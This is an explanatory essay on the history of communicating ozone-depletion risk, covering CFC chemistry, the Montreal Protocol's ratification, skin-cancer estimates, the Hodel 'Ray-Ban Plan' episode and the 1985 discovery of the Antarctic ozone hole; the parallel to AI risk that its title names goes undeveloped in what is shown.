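# How the risk of ozone depletion was communicated to the public, and whether AI risk can be made as visible

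## The ozone problem and how it became public, 1974 to 1999

Ozone depletion is the thinning of the ozone layer by industrial chemicals, chiefly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used for decades in spray cans, refrigerators, foams and solvents. A thinner layer lets more ultraviolet light reach the ground, which causes more skin cancer and cataracts. Two chemists described the danger in 1974, before anyone had measured any loss. By the end of the century, most governments had agreed to end CFC production, and "the ozone hole" was a widely known name for the severe thinning over Antarctica each southern spring. The hazard was invisible, slow and global, and few such hazards become common knowledge, so the case is useful to people who have to explain similar dangers, including the risks of advanced AI.

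### What the ozone layer does

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of the usual two. About 90 per cent of it lies in the stratosphere, which begins some 10 km up, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA)'s *Introduction* to a set of questions and answers by an international group of scientists. The ozone layer is the part of the stratosphere, roughly 15 to 35 km up, where the gas is most plentiful. Even there it is scarce, at concentrations never much above 10 parts per million, according to the National Academies' *The Ozone Layer and Ultraviolet Radiation*.

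The ozone layer matters because it absorbs harmful ultraviolet light from the sun. NOAA's *Why do we care about atmospheric ozone?* divides this light into three bands by wavelength. The ozone layer absorbs all of the UV-C, which has the shortest wavelengths and is the most dangerous, and lets through almost all of the UV-A, which has the longest. UV-B lies between them, at about 280 to 315 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Ozone blocks most of it, so the dose that reaches the ground depends on how much ozone is overhead. UV-B burns the skin, raises the risk of skin cancer and cataracts, suppresses the immune system, and harms crops and small marine organisms.

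Ozone was awkward to explain to the public from the start, because it is protective 20 km up but a pollutant near the ground. Ground-level ozone forms from traffic and factory fumes and irritates the lungs.

Scientists measure the ozone layer in Dobson units (DU), which express the total amount of ozone above a point on the ground. If all that ozone were compressed into a layer of pure gas at the surface, every 100 DU would make a layer 1 millimetre thick. The global average is about 300 DU, or 3 millimetres, which NOAA's *How is total ozone distributed over the globe?* compares to the height of two stacked coins. Values typically range from 200 to 500 DU. They are lowest in the tropics and higher towards the poles, and they vary with the seasons and the weather. Scientists define the ozone hole as the area over Antarctica in spring where the total falls below 220 DU, though some ozone remains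 throughout it.

### How CFCs destroy ozone

CFCs react with almost nothing in the lower atmosphere, and rain does not wash them out, so winds spread them around the globe and slowly carry them up to the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. A chlorine atom pulls an oxygen atom off an ozone molecule, then loses it to a loose oxygen atom, and is free to begin again:

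Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine comes out of the second reaction unchanged, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before it leaves the stratosphere, as NOAA's *What are the chlorine and bromine reactions that destroy stratospheric ozone?* explains. The National Academies put the upper figure at 100,000. A trace of chlorine was therefore enough to do damage. The stratosphere held about 1.2 parts per billion in 1970 and about 3 parts per billion in 1985. Bromine, from chemicals such as the halons in fire extinguishers, works in a similar way.

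### Why the hazard was hard to communicate

People could not see ozone depletion, because the eye does not register UV-B and a sky with less ozone looks the same. According to NOAA's *Does depletion of the ozone layer increase ground-level ultraviolet radiation?*, few ground stations measured ultraviolet light well enough to show a long-term trend before the early 1990s, when the treaty was already in force. If a reporter had asked a scientist in 1980 for proof that sunlight had become more dangerous, the scientist could have offered a calculation but no measurement.

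Just before the Antarctic discovery, scientists expected CFCs to cut ozone at high latitudes by about 1 per cent during the 1980s, and by 5 to 10 per cent over the following 50 to 100 years. Susan Solomon, the NOAA chemist who led an expedition to Antarctica in 1986, told the National Academies that these numbers were disturbing but so small that "it was hard to argue that they were even real". Such a small loss was also hard to distinguish from natural variation. The sunspot cycle alone moves global ozone by 1 or 2 per cent, about as much as the loss predicted for the 1980s, and seasonal changes are far larger.

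The harm from ozone depletion can also come decades after the emissions that caused it. A can of hairspray used in 1975 may contribute, very slightly, to a tumour in 2030. Depending on the compound, the main ozone-depleting chemicals last from about 1 to 100 years in the atmosphere, and the long-lived ones drift between its lower and upper parts several times before sunlight breaks them down. World emissions peaked in 1987, but the amount of chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere over the middle latitudes kept rising until 1998, according to NOAA. Skin cancer usually appears long after the exposure that caused it, and NOAA expects the number of extra cases from ozone loss to be highest in the first half of the twenty-first century.

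The ozone layer also recovers slowly after emissions fall, which makes success as hard to show as danger. NASA's *World of Change*, a series of annual satellite maps, ranks the Antarctic hole of 2026 as the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, by average area over the peak weeks of the season. An unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that isolates cold air over the continent, favoured ozone loss that year. Scientists expect Antarctic ozone to return to its 1980 level in the 2070s.

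People could not tell from using a refrigerator or spray can that the CFCs in it were harmful. Companies had put CFCs into these products since the 1930s, partly because the gases were so unreactive that they did not burn and were not poisonous in ordinary use. NOAA's *How do emissions of halogen source gases lead to stratospheric ozone depletion?* lists this low reactivity among the properties that suited them to refrigeration. The same property lets them reach the stratosphere intact. Campaigners against CFCs could not point to people the product had made ill, as campaigners against lead paint or asbestos can. They also could not point to a place where the gases were concentrated, because CFCs mix so thoroughly that the air over Antarctica holds as many CFC molecules as the air over Colorado.

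When the damage did become plain, the losses large enough to alarm people were far from where most of them lived. The World Meteorological Organization's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2002) reports that global average ozone in 1997 to 2001 was about 3 per cent lower than before 1980. The loss was also 3 per cent in the northern middle latitudes, where most Europeans and North Americans live, and 6 per cent in the southern middle latitudes. The tropics showed no significant trend. Over Antarctica, which has no permanent inhabitants, the loss in September and October was 40 to 50 per cent. In San Diego, NOAA finds the sunburning strength of sunlight since 1992 almost indistinguishable from its estimate for the years before depletion.

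### From hypothesis to treaty

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, then both at the University of California, Irvine, published the hypothesis that CFCs would rise intact to the stratosphere and release chlorine there. They thought the resulting ozone loss would be gradual and might escape detection for many years. Both men later argued their case in public. Spray cans were an easy target because they were familiar and had obvious substitutes, and in 1978 the US government banned CFCs as propellants in nearly all of them. The ban did not cover CFCs in refrigeration, foams and solvents.

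Little happened on ozone in the early 1980s that would interest a newspaper reader. The European Community adopted decisions on CFCs in 1980 and 1982, the second under the heading of "precautionary measures", and the World Meteorological Organization issued a scientific assessment in 1981. Americans who had switched to a different deodorant had some reason to think the matter was closed, although CFCs were still accumulating in the atmosphere. A NASA satellite had been recording global ozone since 1978, but its measurements did not attract public attention until some years later.

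In March 1985, governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which 26 nations signed (NOAA, *Are there controls on the production of ozone-depleting substances?*). It provided for research, exchange of information and later agreements, but set no limits on CFCs. In May, British scientists reported a steep springtime loss of ozone over Antarctica, which nobody had predicted.

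Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It was much weaker than the treaty people now remember. It required a 50 per cent cut in the production and consumption of CFCs by 1998, and a freeze on halons. In London in 1990, governments agreed to phase out the most damaging chemicals by 2000 in developed countries and by 2010 in developing countries. In Copenhagen in 1992, they brought the CFC deadline for developed countries forward to 1996.

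The later amendments made a large difference, so the 1987 agreement alone should not be credited with saving the ozone layer. NOAA compares projections of the chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere under each version of the rules. Under the 1987 terms and the London amendment, the total would have kept growing, though more slowly than with no treaty. It first declines in the projection that includes the Copenhagen terms.

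In 1995 Molina and Rowland shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Paul Crutzen, a Dutch chemist who had also studied how ozone is destroyed. Governments tightened the controls again that year in Vienna, then in Montreal in 1997 and in Beijing in 1999.

### How many countries signed, and when

When the Montreal Protocol opened for signature in 1987, 24 states and the European Economic Community signed on the first day. One popular version of the story wrongly has the whole world signing that year. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that deplete the Ozone Layer* lists when each country signed the treaty and when it ratified it, or formally accepted it as binding. The treaty stayed open for signature for a year, in Montreal, in Ottawa and finally at United Nations headquarters in New York. Countries that missed the deadline could still join later without signing,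 and most of the world did so.

| Date | Participation in the Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|
| 16 September 1987 | 24 states and the European Economic Community sign |
| 15 September 1988 | Signature closes with 46 signatories, counting the Community |
| End of 1988 | 30 parties have ratified, counting the Community |
| End of 1989 | About 50 parties |
| End of 1999 | About 170 parties |
| 16 September 2009 | 196 parties; participation becomes universal |

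Mexico was the first to ratify the Montreal Protocol, in March 1988, and the United States followed three weeks later. Some of the original signatories took years to ratify. Senegal, which signed on the opening day, ratified in 1993. China joined in June 1991 and India in June 1992, so for its first two years the treaty did not bind the world's two most populous countries. Ratification became universal when Timor-Leste joined, as the UN Environment Programme announced in *Timor-Leste Makes Montreal Protocol First Global Environmental Agreement to Achieve Universal Ratification* (2009). South Sudan and Palestine have joined since.

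A few dozen countries could still achieve a good deal because CFC use was concentrated. The first 49 nations to ratify accounted for 80 per cent of the world's consumption of the controlled chemicals, according to the National Academies. The precedent is therefore narrower than the popular version, and perhaps more encouraging. The countries that mattered most at the outset agreed first, on modest terms, and bringing in everyone else took 22 years.

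### The work of making it public

Between the hypothesis and the phase-out, many people had to turn atmospheric chemistry into something the public could understand and use. The first task was to quantify the harm by converting a percentage of lost ozone into a number of skin cancers and cataracts. The next was to help people picture the loss, mainly through satellite maps and the word "hole". Someone also had to get the story reported and keep it in the news after the novelty wore off. Some of the chemists chose to argue the case publicly themselves, which hurt their standing with colleagues.

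People who had absorbed the warning then wanted to act on it, and campaigners and manufacturers offered them CFC-free products. Weather and health services advised them daily on how strong the sun would be. The remaining tasks were to check what the public had understood, which was not always what the scientists had meant, and to judge how all of this had affected governments. Anyone who wants the risks of advanced AI to be as widely understood faces the same tasks, starting with working out what can be counted or photographed.

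## Expressing ozone loss as skin cancers and cataracts

Few people could judge whether a 5 per cent loss of ozone was serious, but most knew what skin cancer was. To convert ozone loss into cancer cases, scientists had to estimate how much more ultraviolet light a thinner ozone layer would let through, how much more disease that light would cause, and how many cases this would add in a given population. The arithmetic was simple, but some of the inputs were uncertain by a factor of three or more, and the totals also depended on how many years of cases the forecasters chose to count.

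### From ozone to ultraviolet light

An amplification factor is the percentage rise in one quantity for a 1 per cent change in another. For ozone and sunburning ultraviolet light, it is a little over 1. Scientists at Lauder, in rural New Zealand, found that sunburning light rose by about 1.25 per cent, give or take 0.20, for each 1 per cent fall in ozone, according to NASD's *UV Index*, a guide in an American farm-safety database. The factor tends to be higher when the sun is low.

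For a small loss it is enough to multiply the loss by the factor. For a larger one the effect compounds, as interest does, so scientists use a power law:

UV after ÷ UV before = (ozone before ÷ ozone after)^A

Here A is the amplification factor. If A is 1.2 and ozone falls by 5 per cent, from 100 to 95, sunburning light increases by 6.3 per cent, because 100 ÷ 95, raised to the power 1.2, is 1.063. Multiplying 5 by 1.2 gives 6.0 per cent, which is close enough. But at a 50 per cent loss, like the one over Antarctica in spring, the formula gives an increase of 130 per cent, while multiplication gives only 60 per cent.

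The formula assumes that nothing else in the air changes, as do the estimates in *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol*. Clouds, smoke and smog also block ultraviolet light, so a city whose air gets dirtier can lose ozone overhead without getting more UV-B at street level.

### From ultraviolet light to disease

Sunlight contributes to three main skin cancers. Basal cell and squamous cell carcinomas are common, and doctors group them as non-melanoma or keratinocyte cancers. They rarely kill, but surgery for them is painful and often disfiguring, according to WHO's *Radiation* (2017). Melanoma is much rarer and much more dangerous. To estimate how cases respond to light, epidemiologists use a second power law, with its own factor, B:

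cases after ÷ cases before = (UV after ÷ UV before)^B

They estimated B largely by comparing cancer rates in sunnier and less sunny places, and the results varied widely. The Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Domestic Policy Council Meeting re Stratospheric Ozone* (1987), a folder of papers for a cabinet committee, includes a table of estimates for San Francisco. For a 2 per cent loss of ozone, officials expected basal cell cancer to rise by 2.1 to 7.2 per cent in men and 0.7 to 5.0 per cent in women. They expected squamous cell cancer to rise by 3.2 to 11.7 per cent in men and 3.1 to 13.3 per cent in women.

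If A is 1.2, the estimates for men imply a B of roughly 0.9 to 2.9 for basal cell cancer and 1.3 to 4.6 for squamous cell cancer. For illustration, take B as 1.4 for basal cell cancer and 2.5 for squamous cell cancer, which are within the ranges for both sexes. After a 5 per cent loss of ozone, basal cell cancers then rise by 9 per cent (1.063 to the power 1.4 is 1.09) and squamous cell cancers by about 16.5 per cent (1.063 to the power 2.5 is about 1.165).

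The last step is to apply these percentages to a population. The United States had more than 400,000 cases of non-melanoma skin cancer a year in the mid-1980s, 71 per cent of them basal cell and 29 per cent squamous cell. A 9 per cent increase in 284,000 basal cell cases is about 26,000 extra cases a year, and a 16.5 per cent increase in 116,000 squamous cell cases is about 19,000, for a total of about 45,000. Squamous cell cancers caused at least three-quarters of the 4,000 annual deaths from non-melanoma skin cancer. If deaths rose in proportion to cases, there would be about 600 more a year.

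The table shows how the result for a 5 per cent ozone loss changes with the factors. Its last two rows apply the 1987 estimates for men to everyone.

| Factors used | Basal cell | Squamous cell | Extra US cases a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1.2, B = 1.4 and 2.5 | +9% | +17% | 45,000 |
| A = 1.05 (low end at Lauder) | +8% | +14% | 39,000 |
| A = 1.45 (high end at Lauder) | +11% | +20% | 55,000 |
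| Lowest 1987 estimates | +5% | +8% | 25,000 |
| Highest 1987 estimates | +19% | +32% | 92,000 |

Most of the uncertainty comes from the biology. Physicists understood the link between ozone and light well enough that the remaining uncertainty changes the estimate by only about 10,000 cases in either direction, whereas the range for B makes the highest estimate almost four times the lowest. The increases would not appear at once, because these cancers develop over decades of exposure. The estimates describe a population that has spent its whole life under the thinner ozone layer.

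Ozone loss increases cataracts less than it increases skin cancers. According to *Ozone Layer Depletion and Emerging Public Health Concerns*, each sustained 1 per cent loss of ozone could raise the number of cataracts by 0.5 per cent, so a 5 per cent loss would add about 2.6 per cent.

Speakers and reporters usually reduced all this to a single rule of thumb, but the rules differed. The National Academies report that in 1986 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated 2 per cent more skin cancer for each 1 per cent of ozone lost. With 400,000 cases a year, that is 8,000 more. In 1987 the Los Angeles Times article *Suggests Wearing Hats, Sunscreen Instead of Saving Ozone Layer* gave a "widely accepted estimate" of 20,000 more, a rise of 5 per cent. The newspaper's readers could not tell that the EPA's rule gave less than half as many.

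### The official totals

Forecasters also needed to know how much ozone would be lost, and the estimates kept changing. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences expected continued CFC emissions to eventually remove about 7 per cent of the world's ozone. Its 1979 report raised the figure to 16.5 per cent, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*, a chronology of the controversy. The Academy lowered it to 5–9 per cent in 1982 and 2–4 per cent in 1984, as chemists revised the rates of key reactions.

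With the factors from the worked example, a 16.5 per cent ozone loss would raise squamous cell cancer by 72 per cent, and a 3 per cent loss would raise it by less than 10 per cent. The predicted harm had therefore fallen by more than four-fifths in five years without any new findings about cancer. In 1982 the Academy estimated that each 1 per cent of ozone lost would raise basal cell cancer by 2 to 5 per cent, and squamous cell cancer by about twice as much. Applying the top of the basal cell range, 5 per cent, to all 400,000 cases gives the 20,000 that the newspaper quoted.

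The EPA made the most influential estimates. In November 1986 it predicted 40 million more skin cancers and 800,000 more deaths in the United States by 2075 if CFC emissions kept growing at recent rates, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Decision Near on Curbs Against Ozone Depletion*. In May 1987 Thomas Moore, a member of the president's Council of Economic Advisers, used the agency's new risk assessment in a cost-benefit analysis for the cabinet. He wrote that freezing CFC production and then cutting it by 20 per cent would prevent about 992,900 American deaths from skin cancer, and that a further cut of 30 per cent would prevent another 78,700.

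Those deaths would occur among everyone alive in 1987 and everyone born by 2075. The Domestic Policy Council, the cabinet committee that handled the issue, told President Reagan that the estimates ran to 2165, presumably because someone born in 2075 might live to 90. The economists stated their main assumptions, which were that people would not change how they behaved in the sun, doctors would not find better treatments, and other greenhouse gases, some of which offset ozone loss, would keep increasing. They also relied on a forecast of how fast CFC use would grow, especially in developing countries. Any of these could change a great deal in 178 years, and a figure as precise as 992,900 did not reflect that uncertainty.

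A total over several generations sounds larger than an annual rate because it adds together people who will never be alive at the same time, and because it usually comes without a comparison. Spread evenly from 1987 to 2165, 992,900 deaths is about 5,600 a year. Skin cancer of all kinds was then killing about 9,000 Americans a year, and at that rate would kill 1.6 million over the same period without any ozone loss. An audience is likely to find "nearly a million deaths" much more alarming than "5,600 deaths a year", though both express the same estimate. The annual average is also somewhat misleading, because few of the deaths would occur in the early years and many more in the later ones. A careful speaker would give the total, the period and the number of deaths expected without ozone loss.

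### What the emphasis on cancer gained and lost

Cancer was a useful way to describe ozone loss because people already knew and dreaded the disease. Reagan himself had been treated for skin cancer. The disease felt more personal than chlorine over Antarctica. It was also the harm that officials could count. In the papers for the May 1987 meeting, they wrote that they did not know how much depletion would cause significant damage of any kind, "except possibly for skin cancer".

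Expressing ozone loss as skin cancers and cataracts meant that harms without a number received less attention, even where they might have been large. In laboratory and field trials, ultraviolet light equivalent to a 16 to 25 per cent loss of ozone cut yields by up to a quarter in three-quarters of the soybean varieties tested. Scientists had little or no data on trees. They knew that UV-B injured the larvae of fish, shrimps and crabs, as well as the plankton at the base of the marine food web. The National Academies thought it could reach plankton at depths of 10 to 20 metres. But scientists could not predict what would happen to a fishery, so a newspaper that could print "800,000 deaths" had no equivalent figure for the sea.

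Skin cancer was also mainly a danger to people with light skin. Ultraviolet light still particularly harms lightly pigmented people in sunny places, according to the UNEP scientific panel's 2024 update, *Environmental consequences of interacting effects of changes in stratospheric ozone, ultraviolet radiation*. In 1987, American officials warned the cabinet that developing countries wishing to use CFCs were unlikely to give non-melanoma cancers much weight, because darker skin protects against them. Campaigners in those countries would have done better to talk about cataracts, which dark skin does not prevent, or about damage to crops.

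Expressing ozone loss as skin cancers also risked confusion, because skin cancer was already rising for other reasons. Darrel Rigel, a New York dermatologist, told a congressional subcommittee in 1987 that melanoma had increased by 83 per cent in seven years. He offered no evidence linking the increase to ozone, and the National Academies attributed most skin cancer at the time to lifestyles that put people in strong sun. A listener could easily have thought that CFCs were already causing the cancers of the 1980s. Because those cancers were mostly the result of sunbathing, it was also easier to argue that the remedy was to sunbathe less.

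### The Hodel affair

On Friday 29 May 1987, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Donald Hodel, Reagan's interior secretary, had told the Domestic Policy Council the previous week that the government should consider urging people to wear hats, sunglasses and sun cream as an alternative to controls on CFCs. Environmental groups nicknamed the proposal the "Ray-Ban Plan", and several called for Hodel's resignation. The cartoonist Herblock drew a cartoon about the episode in June, according to *Ozone Diplomacy in the Reagan Administration*.

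David Prosperi, a spokesman for Hodel, said he did not know the exact words but did not deny that Hodel had stressed personal protection. He said Hodel had "no particular affinity" for a public awareness campaign and simply wanted the president to see several options. Time's *Environment* reports that Hodel said much the same. The index in govinfo's *Ozone* lists a statement by Hodel on skin cancer that appeared in the *Congressional Record* on 5 June. Hodel's defenders have since maintained that he never made the remark and that a State Department employee leaked a false version of it.

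Hodel accepted some controls on CFCs, whatever he said in the meeting. National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) says he led a group of officials who questioned the science and opposed deep cuts, but in June his department joined the rest of the council in supporting a freeze. It wanted a 20 per cent cut to take effect only if a majority of countries voted for it after a scientific review, and it opposed scheduling any further cut. It also thought Europe and Japan should ban CFC spray cans, as the United States had, before anyone scheduled more reductions, according to a State Department memorandum, *Ozone Negotiations Letter to Attorney General Meese* (Negroponte, 1987). Time nevertheless reported that Hodel had recommended against signing an agreement, and *RACHEL's Hazardous Waste News #60*, a campaign newsletter, said he had argued for abandoning the treaty altogether.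 Reagan sided with the State Department and the EPA on 24 June.

Officials had suggested personal protection before Hodel did. They wrote in the background paper for the meeting that changes in behaviour had raised skin cancer rates and could therefore also lower them, and they were right. The EPA had assumed in its totals that nobody would respond to stronger sunlight by covering up, and a later review, *Health effects from stratospheric ozone depletion and interactions with climate change* (2003), also concluded that behaviour makes the risks hard to quantify. If the government presents ozone loss as a danger to people's skin, people can reasonably ask why they cannot simply protect their skin. That question would have sounded odd if the public had first heard about the effects on soybeans and plankton.

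David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, agreed that people should wear hats in strong sun, but pointed out that "animals, crops, fish and wildlife aren't going to wear hats and sunglasses". The White House economists gave a reply that holds even if only humans matter. In their notes for the meeting, they argued that people value being able to go outside freely without much protection, so a population that stayed healthy by staying indoors would still have lost something. Doniger's joke probably reached more people, but the economists' reply addressed Hodel's argument more directly.

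### Disputes over melanoma and sunlight at the ground

In 1987, the weakest medical evidence was for the link between ozone loss and melanoma. Officials told the cabinet that the evidence that sunlight caused melanoma was circumstantial. Some studies had found no relation between melanoma and latitude, and outdoor workers got less melanoma than indoor workers, the opposite of what would be expected if risk simply rose with total exposure. The usual explanation is that the pattern of exposure matters as well as the amount, so an office worker who burns on holiday may be at more risk than a farmer with a steady tan. The EPA estimated that each 1 per cent of ozone lost would raise melanoma cases by 1 to 2 per cent and deaths by 0.8 to 1.5 per cent.

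A sharper objection came in 1993, when Richard Setlow and colleagues exposed specially bred fish to light of different wavelengths and concluded that UV-A, which ozone barely blocks, might cause most melanomas. If so, a thinner ozone layer would hardly affect the disease. David Mitchell and colleagues repeated the work with more fish and reported in 2010 that UV-B, but not UV-A, caused melanoma in the fish. The International Agency for Research on Cancer has classed solar radiation as a known human carcinogen since 1992, and the link between ultraviolet exposure and melanoma is now well established, according to *A One Health Perspective on Cancer*. The exact share of melanomas due to UV-B is harder to determine. That share affects the headline figures because melanoma accounts for most of the deaths in recent estimates.

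The other dispute was over whether more ultraviolet light was reaching the ground. In 1988 Joseph Scotto, of the US National Cancer Institute, and colleagues reported in *Science* that meters at eight American stations had recorded no increase between 1974 and 1985 and, if anything, a slight decrease. Opponents of CFC controls cited the result for years, and it was a fair objection to claims that ozone loss was already causing cancer in Americans.

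The finding by Scotto and colleagues was much weaker evidence that ozone loss was harmless. Several of the stations were in or near cities, where haze and ground-level ozone could have absorbed the extra UV-B. The meters also responded to a broad band of wavelengths, including many that ozone hardly affects, so a small loss would barely have changed their readings. When Elizabeth Weatherhead and colleagues re-examined the network in 1997, they found calibration problems that made small trends unreliable. Scotto and colleagues had shown that nobody could yet detect an increase in UV-B over the United States, where the ozone loss up to 1985 was small.

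A flat UV record, which looked like evidence against the scientists in 1988, has since become evidence that the controls worked. *Success of Montreal Protocol Demonstrated by Comparing High-Quality UV Measurements* (McKenzie, Bernhard and colleagues, 2019) compared readings from better instruments at 17 mostly clean-air sites with two computer models of the atmosphere, each run once with the treaty in force and once with CFC emissions continuing unchecked. The measured trends between 1996 and 2018 were small or indistinguishable from zero and matched the runs with the treaty, as *Stratospheric ozone, UV radiation, and climate interactions* summarises. *The effects of exposure to solar radiation on human health* reports that without the treaty, sunburning light would have increased by up to 20 per cent between 1996 and 2020 in the latitudes where most people live.

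### Estimates of cancers avoided

Once the treaty was in force, researchers began using the same calculation to estimate how many cancers it had prevented. They compare the number of cancers in a world with the controls to the number in a modelled world without them. In 2013 Arjan van Dijk and colleagues estimated that by 2030 the Montreal Protocol would be preventing about 2 million skin cancers a year worldwide. *A One Health Perspective on Cancer* gives the figure as up to 2 million additional cases by 2030, but leaves out "a year", which turns an annual rate into a total and makes the benefit look many times smaller.

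The largest numbers come from the EPA's current model, which Sasha Madronich and colleagues described in 2021. It covers Americans born between 1890 and 2100. Full compliance with the treaty and its amendments should prevent 432 million keratinocyte cancers, 11 million melanomas and 2.3 million deaths among them, according to the UNEP panel's 2020 update, *Environmental effects of stratospheric ozone depletion, UV radiation, and interactions with climate*. Madronich and colleagues also estimated 63 million fewer cataracts. For scale, the world had about 6.4 million keratinocyte cancers and 0.3 million melanomas in 2019, according to the panel's 2021 report of the same title.

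The figure of 2.3 million deaths is more than twice the number in Moore's 1987 memorandum, but the two are not directly comparable. Moore estimated the effect of a 50 per cent cut on people alive in 1987 or born by 2075, while the later figure is for a near-total phase-out and includes another 25 years of births. Both estimates also depend on a hypothetical world in which CFC use kept growing for decades. Measurements support the modelled levels of ultraviolet light in the real world, but the cancers avoided cannot be counted directly. The UNEP panel has added that sunlight has benefits, such as vitamin D, and that future estimates should include the treaty's effect on them.

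## Making the satellite image and calling it a hole

Skin-cancer estimates gave people a reason to worry about ozone loss but no picture of it. In May 1985 the British Antarctic Survey published a graph of the sudden thinning over Antarctica, and in August NASA scientists showed a map of it. The graph was better evidence that ozone had fallen, because it covered 27 years at one place. But the map became famous, along with the word "hole", because it showed how large the affected area was.

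### The British graph

The graph came out of a backlog of ozone readings. Observers at Halley Bay, a station on a floating ice shelf, had measured ozone since the late 1950s with a Dobson spectrophotometer, which compares sunlight at two ultraviolet wavelengths, one that ozone absorbs strongly and one that it absorbs weakly. Working out one ozone value with log tables and a slide rule took about ten minutes, and the observers took up to a dozen readings a day. Jonathan Shanklin, a young physicist who wrote computer programs to do the sums, tells the story in the National Library of Scotland's *The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole*. He doubted that spray cans or Concorde, the supersonic airliner, could harm the ozone layer. For an open day in Cambridge, he planned to show the public that the latest values matched those of a decade earlier, but they did not. His boss thought the difference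 might be a one-off. After clearing the backlog, Shanklin plotted the lowest spring value for each year on graph paper and found a systematic decline.

He and two colleagues sent a paper to *Nature* around Christmas 1984. The paper, *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* (Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin, 1985), reported that spring ozone values "have now fallen considerably". The October loss was about 30 per cent, according to Physics Today's *The Antarctic ozone hole*. Winds in the lower stratosphere had apparently not changed, so the three suggested that chlorine was responsible and that extreme cold made the Antarctic stratosphere unusually sensitive to it.

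Joseph Farman, the lead author, and his co-authors designed their graphs to persuade. The historian Sebastian Grevsmühl found this from an interview with Farman and from Shanklin's papers (*A visual history of the ozone hole*, 2017). The best-known graph plots the average October ozone for each year. A panel below it plots the February averages, which show no comparable fall, so a reader can see that the collapse happened only in spring. For another graph, Farman devised a new format. He drew a band between the highest and lowest values recorded from 1957 to 1973, then added the recent October readings, which lie well below it.

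In an early draft, Shanklin used a much longer time axis, on which ozone seemed to decline smoothly. The published graph has a shorter one, which makes the fall look steep. Halving the length of a time axis doubles the slope of every line without changing the data. The choice was defensible because a loss of almost a third in about ten years is fast, and the graph shows the margin of error on each point. But the same technique can make a trivial decline look alarming, so the numbers on the vertical axis matter more than the slope.

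The authors also plotted the concentrations of two CFCs on the October graph, with the CFC scale upside down so that rising CFCs ran downwards with falling ozone. The match looks convincing, and they were right to suspect CFCs, but the graph could not establish the cause. Almost any two steadily changing quantities appear to move together if an author can choose the scales freely. In 1985 nobody knew how CFCs could destroy so much ozone over Antarctica. Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed in 1986 that the crucial reactions took place on the particles of polar stratospheric clouds, and a NASA aircraft expedition found strong evidence for this in 1987. Until then it was reasonable to suspect the solar cycle or an upwelling of ozone-poor air.

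Farman believed that even a lay reader of the graphs would find it "perfectly obvious what's going on". Scientists responded quickly, but Grevsmühl finds that few news outlets noticed the paper and even fewer noticed the graphs. He thinks this was partly because a graph from one station could not show how far the loss extended. The Survey measured ozone at only two places in the Antarctic region, and by luck Halley Bay lay near the centre of the thinning. A newspaper that printed the graph would also have had to explain what a Dobson unit was and why ozone levels over a remote ice shelf in October should concern its readers.

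### From satellite readings to a map

NASA already had the data to show the extent of the loss. Its Nimbus 7 satellite carried the Total Ozone Mapping Spectrometer (TOMS), which took about 140,000 readings a day. TOMS measured the ultraviolet sunlight that the atmosphere scattered back into space. Ozone absorbs some ultraviolet wavelengths more strongly than others, so scientists could estimate the total ozone from these measurements.

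In this conversion, a small error in the measured light could produce a large error in the result. Bhartia and McPeters (2018) explain in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* that they and their colleagues at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center handled this problem by giving the software 21 standard profiles, which are typical patterns of how much ozone lies at each height. The totals in these profiles ran from 200 to 650 DU, so the software had no suitable profile for a reading that implied 150 DU.

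Out of about 50 million readings a year, a few were bound to be wrong because of faulty transmission or random noise, and noise was worse when the sun was low, as it is in the Antarctic spring. Before 1983 nobody had reliably measured ozone below 180 DU anywhere, so the programmers set the software to flag any value below that as a possible error.

Slow computers and poor data links kept the NASA team about nine months behind, so it did not process the readings for October 1983 until the summer of 1984. The number of flags over Antarctica then jumped. The scientists first suspected the instrument, which was more than five years old and had been designed to last one year. But its readings for the rest of the world looked normal, so they searched for an independent measurement from the ground.

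The international archive of ozone data held one suitable record, from the American station at the South Pole. The station had reported about 300 DU from its Dobson instrument, while the satellite readings were below 180. The station's figures were wrong because its operators had measured at the wrong wavelengths, and scientists withdrew the figures in 1986. The NASA team had therefore followed a sensible procedure but got a misleading answer. Correct values existed for Halley Bay, but the British did not send their data to the archive.

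In October 1984, new readings from the South Pole matched the satellite data. By December the team was confident enough to submit a summary of its findings for a conference to be held in Prague the following August.

The team still needed profiles for values under 200 DU, so it extrapolated from the existing profiles for 250 and 200 DU. For example, if the 250 DU profile had 50 units of ozone at some height and the 200 DU profile had 40, the team would assume 30 units at that height in a 150 DU profile. Balloon measurements later showed that the real profiles had a different shape in the lower stratosphere, but the totals on the first maps were fairly accurate.

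### The story of the discarded data

In the popular version of these events, NASA's computers threw away the low values, and nobody at the agency knew until the British paper appeared. A German newspaper told it this way in November 1987. Lawrence Hall of Science's *OZ6. The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85*, a teaching text, says the scientists instructed the computer to ignore readings outside the expected range, and asks students what advice they would give the scientists.

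The story persists because part of it is true. The software did flag the low values and set them aside, and the British did publish first. But the software kept the flagged data, and the NASA team was studying them almost a year before the British paper came out. Richard McPeters, who headed NASA's ozone processing team, explained this in a letter that the statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim printed in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990). McPeters traced the myth to a colleague who had not been working on the ozone data at the time and gave a wrong answer on the television programme NOVA, and he said the story was "very hard to correct without appearing defensive".

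The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt admits in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (2017) that he had often told the standard version before he looked for a reference. He later added the 1984 conference summary to his article. It is the best evidence in the dispute because the NASA team submitted it about five months before the British paper appeared. The two groups were writing up the same discovery in the same month without knowing it.

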